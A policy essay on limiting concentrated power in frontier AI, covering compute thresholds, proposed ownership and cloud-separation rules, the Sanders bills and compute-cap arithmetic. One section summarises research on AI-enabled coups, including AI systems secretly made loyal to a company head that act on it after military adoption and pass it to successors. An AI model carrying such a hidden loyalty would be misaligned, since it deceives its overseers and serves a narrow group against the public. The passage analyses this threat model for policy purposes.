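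Besides spending tests, they suggest a hybrid trigger, in which training one model with more than 10^26 FLOP brings the whole company under the law. SB 53, which Newsom signed less than three months after their paper appeared, is close to this hybrid. A model's training compute determines whether the law applies, but a large developer's plan must also cover its security and internal governance.

A company might try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and that an attempt would be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier. This is convincing for subsidiaries, but less so for a cloud company that has a large minority stake in a laboratory and a contract to supply its chips. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue only if one company controls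 the other or a third party controls both, and the Federal Reserve needed four tiers and a long list of relationships to define control of a bank.

They find it harder to answer the objection that dangerous abilities may spread. If a company far behind the frontier can build a model that helps terrorists make a virus, a rule for the biggest spenders will miss it. They admit they have no very good answer, beyond making society more resilient to attacks. But this objection matters much less for a rule against concentrated power, because an ability that hundreds of companies share does not give any one of them much power over the rest.

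### The trouble with revenue

Newsom's experts were wary of company-size tests. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) warned that small organisations can build very influential models, as DeepSeek had. They added that conventional measures such as headcount might miss OpenAI or Anthropic but cover a huge manufacturer that was only trying out AI. These are good objections to general measures of size, but they are weaker against Ball and Ramakrishnan's test, which counts only spending on general-purpose AI.

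The states chose a general measure anyway, but it applies only to companies that also pass the compute threshold. This avoids the manufacturer problem, but the measure can still miss AI developers with little revenue. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, reached a valuation of $32 billion in April 2025 without having sold a product. If such a company trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, it would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would not have to publish a safety plan. ARI's spending test would probably cover it.

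Revenue thresholds also lag behind a company's growth. A developer that trains a frontier model in 2026, earns $100 million that year and earns $2 billion in 2027 would first count as large in January 2028. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois requires audits from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The requirement would therefore not apply to this company until the end of March 2028.

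A law that covers only companies meeting both a compute threshold and a size threshold is less likely to burden harmless companies but more likely to miss dangerous ones. In the EU, a model can come under the law in either of two ways. A model above the compute threshold is presumed to be covered, and the Commission can add models below it. This gives officials more discretion, but it suits a threshold that nobody expects to stay accurate.

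### How well training compute measures what a model can do

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, performance that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in about 27 months. The estimate is rough, and their data are also consistent with halving times of five to fourteen months. The same drop could therefore take from a year and a half to nearly four years, which is a short time even at the slow end for a threshold written into a statute.

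Training compute also excludes the computation used to run a model after its release. Since OpenAI released o1 in 2024, developers have improved results by having models reason at length before answering. A model with 400 billion parameters performs roughly 8 × 10^11 operations for each token it produces, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 8 × 10^14. An answer that follows 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes about a hundred times as much and may be far better, even though the model's training compute is the same.

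Developers can also transfer much of a large model's skill to a small one through distillation, which means training the small model on the large one's outputs. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a 32-billion-parameter model that it had trained this way on about 800,000 examples. DeepSeek reported that the model beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several mathematics and coding tests.

Suppose the model with 400 billion parameters writes a trillion tokens of text, and the developer uses them to train a model with 20 billion parameters:

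| Step | Compute |
|---|---|
| Writing the text | 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 8 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Training the small model | 6 × (2 × 10^10) × 10^12 = 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Total | 9.2 × 10^23 FLOP |

The preamble to the EU's act counts both steps, producing the training text and training the model on it. SB 53 mentions the original training, fine-tuning and other modifications but not the production of training text, so an American developer could argue that only the second step counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan predicted that different jurisdictions would answer such questions differently. The difference doesn't matter here, because even the total is less than a tenth of the EU threshold. The 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP that went into the large model is not included in either figure.

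The first version of New York's RAISE Act tried to close this gap by also covering a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for it cost more than $5 million. But the amended act's definition of a frontier model, as given in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), relies only on the 10^26 threshold. The earlier clause would still have missed cheap distillation, since training a small model on 800,000 examples costs far less than $5 million.

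GPT-5, released in August 2025, six months after GPT-4.5, was better at most difficult tasks, yet Epoch AI estimated that it had used less training compute. OpenAI seems to have gained more from additional training on reasoning problems than from a bigger initial run. OpenAI has not published either model's training compute, but if the estimate is right, a threshold set between the two would have covered the weaker model and missed the stronger one. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs, so the comparison does not show that compute has stopped mattering.

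The thresholds exclude some capable models and will cover many ordinary ones. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26. In August 2026 ARI still said that only the largest training runs reach 10^26. If the forecast is roughly right, that will soon stop being true, and regulators will be reading reports on dozens of models that are no longer close to the frontier.

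Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold that would cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. They expected it to add only about 14 to 16 models a year. Whether this is better than a fixed threshold depends on the law's purpose. Toner and Fist distinguish between models at the frontier and models above a certain level of danger. A moving threshold suits the first group, but it would exempt a dangerous model once a competitor trained a bigger one, even though the danger hadn't changed. This is less of a drawback for a law about power, because a company's power depends on how far it is ahead of others.

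Finally, a developer can spread a training run across several sites. This does not change whether a model is covered, because the statutes count the total compute across all sites, but it may make an undeclared run harder to detect. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) expect the companies with the most chips to stay ahead despite distributed training.

### Compute as a first filter

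Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these criticisms. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that training compute should not be used alone, and that if lawmakers use it at all, it may work best as an easy-to-apply initial filter for finding developers that deserve a closer look. Some mistakes by the filter are acceptable if a second stage corrects them. In the EU, developers can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate models the filter missed, but the American laws have no such second stage. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend changes to its definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

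The best argument for compute thresholds is that developers know roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, because they have to budget for it. They can test a model's abilities only once there is something to test, and they can count users only after release. A duty to protect a model from theft during training can't work if the developer learns only afterwards that it applied.

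A compute threshold also gives developers no reason to avoid testing for dangerous abilities, because the amount of compute used in training doesn't depend on what they choose to measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if a law applied only to models with proven dangerous abilities, a company could avoid the law by not testing for them.

Outsiders can in principle check compute too, because data centre owners know how many chips a customer used and for how long. This matters when companies would otherwise decide for themselves whether a law covers them. New York City requires employers to publish audits of some automated hiring tools, but largely lets each employer judge whether its tool falls under the rule. Lucas Wright and colleagues looked at 391 employers in 2024 and found audits from only 18. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law and how many had decided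 it did not apply to them.

These are good reasons to use training compute to decide who must report to a regulator, and a mistake does little harm when the only consequence is a report. They do not apply well to a rule against concentrated power. Two companies could train identical models with identical amounts of compute, but if one has enough chips to run a million copies and the other only a thousand, the first can do far more with its model. A limit on the total chips a company controls would distinguish between them, but no threshold now in force does.

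## Proposals to limit who may own and control AI developers (2023–2026)

Regulators can use a compute threshold to decide which AI developers to watch, but the threshold does not change who owns them. Since 2023, a few lawyers, researchers and politicians have proposed rules that would change ownership. Several of these proposals concern cloud companies, because developers without enough chips of their own depend on these companies for compute and often for money. The most drastic proposal would make the American government half-owner of every large AI company.

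### Separating the clouds from the models

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024; earlier version circulated October 2023) divide the AI industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. They find the chip and cloud layers highly concentrated. Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate the cloud market and also sell AI products that compete with those of their cloud customers.

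The professors' main structural proposal is to separate cloud computing from the layers above it. It would apply to any company that runs a cloud business, with no size threshold. Amazon, for example, could rent out computers or develop AI models, but not both. A cloud provider would then resemble an electricity company, which supplies bakeries and cinemas on the same terms because it owns neither.

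Suppose a cloud company spends $1.50 to run a chip for an hour and charges customers $2.50. A training run of 50 million chip-hours costs its own laboratory $75 million and an outside developer $125 million. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a report for CSET, counts this access at cost among the large companies' most significant advantages. If the laboratory becomes independent, both pay $125 million. But the laboratory then pays $50 million more for the same model, so it may raise its prices or train a smaller one.

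Narechania and Sitaraman, like Khan, prefer separation to a duty of equal treatment because it leaves a regulator less to monitor. They add that enforcing equal treatment may depend on complaints from customers who are afraid of their supplier. Their historical example, the railway commodities clause, is less encouraging than they suggest, because railway owners kept their coal by moving it into sister companies. Separation is therefore easy to enforce only if the law defines control well. They also accept that an independent cloud provider could still overcharge customers or turn them away, so they see equal-access duties as a complement to separation.

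One weakness of their marker is that a company could comply by closing its cloud to outsiders and keeping the chips for its own models, which would leave other developers with less compute to rent. Amazon is very unlikely to give up such a profitable business, but a company that valued its models more than its cloud might. The rule would also miss a developer that builds data centres only for itself. According to Corrigan, Meta's spending of about $27 billion on data centres in 2024 is an example of how the richest companies can avoid depending on a cloud provider.

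Corrigan treats separation as one option among many. He suggests antitrust authorities could seek it in court, but warns that such cases take years and the harm may be irreparable by the time they end. His other options include making it easier to switch cloud providers, banning exit fees, funding research into smaller models and setting up a government-run cloud. Most of these are conduct rules or subsidies.

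Corrigan's best historical evidence comes from AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, which invented the answering machine but kept it off the market for fear of hurting its main business. In 1956 a settlement with the government required AT&T to license more than 7,800 patents free of charge and barred it from industries outside telecommunications. Economists later found that follow-on innovation in other fields rose by 15 per cent. Corrigan attributes this increase to the patents, however, so the case provides little evidence of what the ban on other industries achieved.

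### Shareholdings and shared directors

Separating a cloud company from its own AI laboratory would achieve little if the company could then buy a large stake in another. The Federal Trade Commission staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. It put the total investment at more than $20 billion. In return, the cloud companies received shares, part of the developers' revenue, and certain rights to consultation, control or exclusivity. The report said the partnerships might affect other companies' access to computing resources, but did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, described the report's significance under President Trump as uncertain.

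Sharma (2026), in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, wants the authorities to use those findings to make the companies divest their stakes. The criterion for divestiture would be a shareholding in a developer that might otherwise become a competitor. But Sharma relies on existing antitrust law, so a court would still have to consider the effect on competition in each case.

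One of Sharma's concerns is circular investment between cloud companies and AI developers. A cloud company invests in a developer, the developer spends the money on the investor's cloud, and the investor records it as revenue. When the developer's valuation rises, the investor's reported profits rise too. Amazon's earnings for the first quarter of 2026 included $16.8 billion from its stake in Anthropic. If one of these companies failed, the others could suffer heavy losses.

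The evidence on competition is clearest for Microsoft, which owns about 27 per cent of OpenAI's commercial company and can use OpenAI's technology until 2032. Sharma cites emails from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In them, Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, doubted that OpenAI was close to AGI but worried that it might "ditch Azure for AWS". This suggests that Microsoft invested partly to protect its cloud business.

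Microsoft's 27 per cent stake in OpenAI would count as control under American banking rules if it carried ordinary votes. But OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the commercial company's board, so Microsoft's influence probably depends more on its contracts than on its shares. Forcing Microsoft to sell its shares would leave those contracts in place unless a court cancelled them too. In March 2025 Britain's competition authority found that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but did not control its policy, and decided that there was no merger to investigate.

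*A 'Minority Report' on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* defends these partnerships as an efficient division of labour, in which cloud companies supply money and computers while developers supply new ideas. This is a good reason not to ban such investments. Without them, OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to sell themselves outright, which would have given the cloud companies more control. The argument is a weaker reason to let investors keep their stakes indefinitely, because when one shareholder sells to another, the developer keeps the money it has already received.

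American law already contains one structural limit on personal ties between companies. Section 8 of the Clayton Act bars anyone from serving as a director or senior officer of two competing companies above a certain size ($51.38 million of capital and accumulated profits in 2025), whether or not the arrangement has done any harm. The usual remedy is for the person to resign. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, left Apple's board in 2009 as the two companies became competitors in phones and the FTC looked into the overlap.

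The section exempts companies that compete only slightly, including when the competing sales are below 2 per cent of either company's total. A conglomerate with $300 billion in yearly sales could therefore have almost $6 billion of sales in competition with a laboratory and still share a director with it. The section covers directors and officers but does not mention observers, who attend board meetings without a vote. Microsoft had an observer at OpenAI until July 2024. Sharma argues that the ban should also stop companies from using observers to steer a competitor's decisions.

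In November 2026 Nikolas Guggenberger, a law professor at the University of Houston, called in the Los Angeles Times for investigations of shared directors, circular financing and minority stakes. He also wants structural separation wherever one company controls a bottleneck in the AI industry. The term "bottleneck" is flexible enough to cover chips as well as cloud services, but companies would dispute what counts as one, just as they dispute market definitions.

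### Half the stock of every large AI company

On 18 June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, numbered S. 4825, which would require large AI companies to hand over half their stock to a public fund. The marker is yearly gross receipts from AI businesses, and the threshold is $200 million. Four kinds of business count:

1. AI data centres. These include sites that run AI models at scale, and sites above 20 megawatts with liquid cooling or very power-hungry racks.
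2. AI computing infrastructure, meaning chips and products containing chips for use in AI data centres or in training and running models at scale.
3. AI services, meaning the development, distribution or sale of a model trained with at least 10^25 operations.
4. Advanced robotics for commercial or industrial use.

This definition covers far more than the frontier developers. A company with $250 million in sales of self-driving tractors, or of network switches for AI data centres, would qualify. A laboratory without a product, such as Safe Superintelligence, would not qualify while it had no sales.

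The compute threshold is better designed than most because the Treasury would adjust it every year to reflect more efficient training methods. If developers needed only half the compute for the same result, the threshold would fall to 5 × 10^24. Measuring efficiency is difficult, but officials could update the threshold without a new law from Congress.

A covered company would pay the tax in new shares. If it had 100 million shares, it would issue another 100 million to the fund, and a founder's 30 per cent stake would fall to 15 per cent. The company would also have to match any shares it issued later, including those it gave to employees. The fund would receive the same mix of share classes as the other owners, so founders could not keep control through a class with extra votes. American Action Forum, a policy institute critical of the plan, points out that the bill overrides company bylaws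 and the shareholder votes that new stock usually requires.

With exactly half the votes, the government could block any decision that needed a majority, but would need the support of at least one other shareholder to pass one. A buyback could give it a majority. If the company in the example bought 10 million shares from its other owners, the fund would hold 100 million of the remaining 190 million, or nearly 53 per cent. A company that underpaid the tax would owe enough stock to raise the government's share to 60 per cent.

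The bill would also require companies to separate their AI businesses from all their other businesses, which is not the kind of structural separation that Narechania and Sitaraman want. Google could keep its models, AI chips and AI data centres together, since they all count as AI, but it would have to give up maps and email. It is unclear whether its search engine would count as AI, now that a model generates many of its answers. Companies would have 90 days to complete the separation, whereas the railways had almost two years to prepare for the commodities clause.

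The separation clause is also loosely drafted. It bars any entity engaged in a business other than AI from holding a covered company. If "holding" includes owning a few shares, the clause would exclude pension funds and most investment firms. If it means control, Microsoft might be able to keep its stake in OpenAI, although other parts of the clause would still restrict what Microsoft's own AI business could own.

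*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, estimates that yearly payments of 5 per cent could give every American more than $1,000. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, which is enough to do that. But the bill bars any payment that would require the fund to sell its shares, and AI companies rarely pay dividends anywhere near 5 per cent of their value. The bill does not specify where the rest of the cash would come from.

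The bill's opening findings could help AI companies challenge it in court as a bill of attainder. The findings accuse a few "oligarchs" of having "essentially stolen the creative work of hundreds of millions of people". TikTok's bill-of-attainder claim rested on little more than stray remarks, but AI companies could quote the law itself. In the bill's favour, it names no company and would apply to any business that later passed the threshold.

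### A ban on systems instead of a limit on owners

Sanders took a different approach in September 2026 with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, sponsored with Representative Greg Casar of Texas, which restricts AI systems mainly by what they can do. According to the Associated Press, it would permanently ban any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause the most advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence writes safety rules, and later systems would need government approval before release. MeriTalk (2026) reports that companies that broke the law could be forced to dissolve, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison.

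The bill would prohibit certain AI systems regardless of the developer's size. A start-up with thirty employees and one prohibited system would violate it, but a company could own every data centre in the country if its systems stayed below the threshold. The bill addresses concentrated power by prohibiting systems able to overthrow governments, but it would do nothing about a company that became too powerful through ordinary products and a very large number of customers. The Associated Press gave the bill little chance of passing in a Republican Congress.

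| Proposal | Marker | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Narechania and Sitaraman | Running a cloud business | Separation from models and applications |
| Corrigan's antitrust option | A large technology company's ownership of a cloud | Separation from the rest of the company, through the courts |
| Sharma | A stake in a potential competitor | Divestiture, through the courts |
| Clayton Act, section 8 (already law) | Positions at two competing companies | Disqualification from one of them |
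| Sanders, June 2026 | More than $200 million a year from AI | Transfer of half the stock, and separation from other businesses |
| Sanders and Casar, September 2026 | Mainly the abilities of an AI system | Ban, pause and government approval |

### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face is a useful test of these proposals. Nvidia is the leading designer of AI chips, and Hugging Face runs a popular website where developers publish and download models. In September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it would pay $12.93 billion for the company and promised to keep it open.

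Nvidia might gain from promoting models that run best on its chips, or from seeing which developers were experimenting with a competitor's. Its promise concerns conduct, so someone would have to monitor its compliance for years. Ordinary merger thresholds would not help much either, because the two companies mostly sell different things and the purchase would barely raise the concentration index in any market.

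The separation proposals differ on whether Nvidia could own Hugging Face. Narechania and Sitaraman would mainly separate clouds from models, a rule that does not obviously apply to a chip designer. But they also suggest that regulators could leave chips and clouds together and separate both from the layers above, which would block the purchase. Guggenberger's proposal would also block it if a regulator decided that Nvidia's chips were a bottleneck. The June Sanders bill would let Nvidia keep Hugging Face, since both would probably count as AI businesses, but would make it give up its business in graphics cards for video games.

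The case for blocking the deal is only moderate, because developers can publish their models on other sites much more easily than a bank can move its systems from one cloud to another. But a promise of openness is not very reassuring. Narechania and Sitaraman note that companies can use free software to strengthen their position, as Meta did with PyTorch, a set of programming tools whose popularity with researchers made it easier for Meta to use their work.

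### Why control might become permanent

Most of these proposals address concerns about prices, innovation or inequality. Research on AI-enabled seizures of power offers another reason to restrict ownership early: whoever controls the leading developer might become impossible to remove.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, describes three ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed only him, so he would no longer need other people's cooperation. The head of an AI company could make its systems secretly loyal to himself, and they would act on that loyalty only after the armed forces had adopted them. A few insiders could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, hack and persuade better than anyone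 who might oppose them.

A small lead could also become a very large one if AI systems took over AI research. Suppose one company automates its research six months before its closest competitor and then makes progress ten times as fast. By the time the competitor automates its own research, the leader has made five years' worth of progress at the old speed. If the leader's systems also had a secret loyalty, they could build it into their successors. Nobody knows whether progress would speed up this much, because it may still be limited by chips and experiments after it is no longer limited by researchers.

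Despite this diagnosis, the research mostly does not recommend limits on ownership. Forethought makes six main recommendations in its summary. AI companies should set and enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several independent parties. Governments should adopt principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading developers more closely, and buy AI for critical purposes from more than one supplier. Four of these recommendations regulate or monitor behaviour, while the two on sharing systems and using several suppliers disperse access to AI. None would force a company to sell anything or cap what it may hold. 80,000 Hours discusses similar remedies, including transparency and protection for whistleblowers.

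This emphasis makes sense because the danger comes from access to powerful systems, and ownership is an imperfect guide to who has it. A million small shareholders might own a company in which three engineers could secretly alter the main model. A limit on shareholdings would not stop the engineers, but an independent audit might. A president could also misuse AI without owning any shares. However, audits work only if the company lets the auditors in and someone can act on what they find, which is most doubtful when one company is far ahead. Structural limits would therefore be most useful for preventing any company from getting that far ahead, while conduct rules would deal with the people inside each company.

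### Whether dispersing control makes AI safer

FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson sees little need to intervene among model developers. In Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026), he calls their competition "pretty ferocious" and points to near-weekly releases from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. He also thinks the cost of a competitive model is falling. He worries more about existing monopolies in chips, energy and construction, and about companies buying control of a chokepoint. That concern could justify a close look at Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face.

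Ferguson's evidence is good on customers, since a developer that raised its prices too far would lose business to the others, but it doesn't settle the question of power. Guggenberger counts five people who effectively control the development of frontier AI, and fierce competition among them gives the public no say in what any of them does with a system before its release. One developer can also win the race, even if it is close. Ferguson declined to say how many laboratories would be enough.

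Another objection is that dispersed control would make AI more dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that choose how much care to take while racing to build the first very powerful AI. Adding teams can increase the chance of disaster, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. With more developers, a dangerous ability could also spread from more places. If each developer had an independent 2 per cent chance each year of releasing something disastrous, the annual chance of at least one such release would be about 10 per cent with five developers and 33 per cent with twenty.

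The objection is serious, but it applies much more to some proposals than to others. Separating Google's laboratory from its cloud business would not increase the number of frontier laboratories, and neither would Microsoft selling its OpenAI shares. Independent laboratories might race harder without a rich parent to support them, or they might slow down because compute cost them more. Corrigan supports open models and cheaper training, which would do more to increase the number of developers, so the argument about dangerous abilities applies more strongly to these proposals. Forethought proposes limiting this risk by sharing powerful systems only with selected parties.

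In a 2024 essay, Hadshar and Davidson considered the extreme alternative, in which Western countries would combine their efforts in a single AI project. They were unsure how this would affect racing and security, since it would end competition among Western companies but might provoke China to speed up. They were more confident that it would concentrate power, and on balance they leaned against it. Their judgement seems reasonable, though it rests on forecasts that nobody can test in advance.

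The most common political objection concerns rivalry with China. Critics told The Center Square that the June Sanders bill would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad. The bill would partly address relocation by treating many companies that move as American if they keep the same majority owners or are still run from the United States. It would be harder to stop founders from starting their next company in another country.

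Corrigan replies that concentration may itself weaken the United States against China. A few similar American companies, all building ever-larger models, are likely to share the same blind spots, and he suggests that a more varied industry might have produced a company like DeepSeek at home. Guggenberger adds that monopoly gives foreign spies an easier target. These replies work fairly well for separation, though Corrigan concedes that large companies are better placed to compete with foreign ones and that too much competition can reduce innovation. They do not apply to a law that pauses development altogether. Sanders, who proposes such a pause, relies instead on an agreement with China, which he compares to the nuclear arms treaty between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. But his bill could become law before any such agreement existed, and the United States would be at a disadvantage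 until China signed.

### The state as owner and referee

A rule that takes power from AI companies may give it to the government. This is the most serious problem with the June Sanders bill, which would place half the votes in every covered AI developer, chip maker and data-centre company under a single commission. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, whom Leddy quotes in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, notes that the government already buys from, taxes and investigates these companies, and can prosecute or subsidise them. He doubts that it could do all this neutrally as a part-owner. Sharma, who wants to break the links between cloud companies and laboratories, also opposes government stakes.

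The bill contains safeguards. The president would appoint seven commissioners with the Senate's approval, and no more than four could belong to one party. They could not own AI shares or work for a covered company for five years after leaving. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter, and its representatives on company boards would have to promote goals such as public safety, fair competition and workers' welfare.

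These protections are weaker than they look. The president would have to choose commissioners from lists drawn up by the majority leader of the Senate and the Speaker of the House, both of whom may belong to the president's party. The president could dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but the same words protect members of the FTC, and President Trump dismissed two of its Democratic members in March 2025. In August 2025 he demanded that the head of the chip maker Intel resign, and about two weeks later the government agreed to take a stake of nearly 10 per cent in the company. A president with influence over the commission could weaken independent owners and reward loyal ones, much as Henry VII could by licensing retainers.

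Sanders would reply that a few unelected billionaires already make these decisions. His office says the public must be able to "slow it down". But the commission might not be able to do this, because the bill forbids it to vote its shares in any way that coordinates the competitive conduct of companies in the same market. A joint pause by OpenAI and Anthropic could well count as coordination. If the commission had to slow one company at a time, the others would move ahead.

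The September bill would also give officials a great deal of discretion, since no one could release an advanced system to the public without the new department's approval. Published safety rules would limit that discretion, and companies would at least know what the department was meant to judge.

Separation leaves officials less to decide, at least once the law has defined the two businesses and what counts as control. A government that wanted the public to share in AI profits could also take non-voting shares or limit its holdings. Norway's national oil fund may not hold more than 10 per cent of the voting shares in any listed company. An American fund with the same limit could still pay citizens but would have far less power over the companies it invested in.

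## Limits on compute, data and distribution, tested on the companies of 2026

Breaking up AI developers or giving the public shares in them changes who owns them. A legislature could also limit the compute, data and distribution that make a developer powerful, whoever owns it. Each resource would need its own rule, because a company can have plenty of one and hardly any of another. Compute is the easiest of the three to count.

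### A cap on the world's AI chips

A simple draft rule would bar any company, together with the companies it controls, from owning more than 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power. It would count all the machines a company owns, whether it trains new models on them, runs existing ones or rents them to others, while the training-compute thresholds in current laws cover only the computation used to train a single model.

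Some chips are much faster than others, so the rule needs a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts every chip into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, by dividing the chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

The latest full estimates are for the end of 2025, when chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents:

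| Owner | Millions of H100-equivalents | Share of the world total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About 5 | 25% |
| Microsoft | Just under 3.5 | 17% |
| Amazon | About 2.5 | 12–13% |
| Meta | About 2.3 | 11–12% |
| Oracle | Just over 1 | 5% |
| All Chinese companies together | Just over 1 | Just over 5% |

Only Google exceeds the cap, mostly because of the TPUs it designs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents for those chips. Even at the bottom of that range, Google would own about 22 per cent of the world total.

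Epoch AI estimates that the five American companies in the table increased their combined share from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent at the end of 2025. Stead and Hobbs write that Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone control more than two-thirds of the world's AI compute, but they own about 55 per cent according to the table.

To enforce the cap, a regulator would need delivery records from chip makers and a register of who holds the chips. Epoch has to work from company accounts, press reports and analysts' estimates. Its totals exclude the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves and chips smuggled into China. The smuggled chips probably don't change the result, since one estimate for 2024 is just over 100,000 chips, or about 0.5 per cent of the world total.

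The unit is a bigger problem, because chips with the same peak speed can differ in memory and software. Epoch AI therefore calls its conversions approximate and considers them most accurate for training. A company that mainly runs finished models could buy chips with plenty of memory and a modest peak speed, and its official count would then understate how much useful work it gets from them.

### Owners and tenants

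A cap on chip ownership would miss OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of the compute in use at the end of 2025: 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's main AI laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI (formerly xAI).

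Suppose the world has 100 units of compute and the cap is 20 per cent. Cloud company A owns 30 units and leases 12 of them to a laboratory, L. Cloud company B owns 22 units and leases 12 of them to L. L owns 2 units itself, and unrelated companies own the other 46.

| Company | Owns | Leases to others | Leases from others | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 12 | 0 | 18 |
| B | 22 | 12 | 0 | 10 |
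| L | 2 | 0 | 24 | 26 |

If the rule counts ownership, A and B exceed the cap and L is far below it. If it counts use, only L exceeds the cap.

The two counts measure different kinds of power. L can train and run more AI than either cloud company while its leases last. But A and B could end those leases, which would leave L with only 2 units.

Companies could satisfy an ownership cap without changing who uses the chips. A could sell L 10 of the units L already rents, and B could sell L another 2. A and B would then own exactly 20 units each, while L would own 14 and still use 26. L would depend less on its suppliers, but the public would be no better protected from L. Something similar may happen to Google's TPUs. Epoch AI (2026) currently counts them all as Google's, but the chip company Broadcom plans to sell some directly to Anthropic.

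A cap on the compute a company uses has a different weakness, because an owner can lower its total by leasing chips out and take them back later. Wccftech reports that SpaceX, which owns xAI's former data centres, rents 220,000 chips to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month and the equivalent of 110,000 chips to Google for $920 million a month. The chips Anthropic rents provide roughly as much compute as 300,000 H100s. If nothing else had changed since the end of 2025, the Anthropic lease alone would have halved the compute SpaceXAI uses.

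SpaceX also rents chips to Reflection AI, a start-up that develops open-source models. According to OODA Loop, the contract runs until the end of 2029, but after the first three months either company can end it with 90 days' notice. SpaceX therefore gives up very little power over the chips by renting them out.

It would be safer to count a leased chip for both the owner and the tenant, unless the owner has given up the right to take it back for several years. A, B and L would then all exceed the cap. Some chips would appear in two companies' counts, which is harmless because the aim is to find everyone with power over a chip.

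Customers would bear part of the burden. L would have to give up 6 of its 26 units and might do so by serving fewer people instead of doing less research. OpenAI used roughly half its compute in 2025 to serve users, so a cap that stopped its growth could mean slower answers or higher prices.

Even use is hard to define when a cloud company sells access to another company's model. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that OpenAI does not operate. Counting those chips as OpenAI's might raise OpenAI's compute total by about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Although OpenAI shares in the revenue, it cannot redirect the chips to its own research, so it makes more sense to count them only for Microsoft.

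### Uncertain totals and state-owned chips

A company's share also depends on the world total, which nobody knows precisely. The figure of 20 million counts chips that makers had sold by the end of 2025, but some were still awaiting installation. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running then if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

Suppose the law set a cap of 10 per cent on use:

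| World total | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million | 14.5% | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| 16 million | 10.9% | 9.9% | 7.4% |
| 20 million | 8.7% | 7.9% | 6.0% |

The cap would cover two, one or none of these laboratories, depending on how long chips take to install. The estimates for each laboratory are also uncertain. DeepMind's 90 per cent range is about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or 6 to 16 per cent of the middle total.

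A regulator could reduce these disputes by publishing an official total each year and letting companies rely on it until the next one. It could also act only when the low end of a company's estimated range was above the cap. Google would probably still exceed a 20 per cent cap on ownership under that rule, but no laboratory would exceed a 20 per cent cap on use.

OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's roughly tripled. If both rates continued, OpenAI's share of the world total would rise from 11 to 20 per cent in a little over two years. Epoch describes a similar calculation for OpenAI and Anthropic together as naive, because neither company can outgrow chip production for long. Even so, a cap that covers no laboratory today could become important before a legislature finishes debating it.

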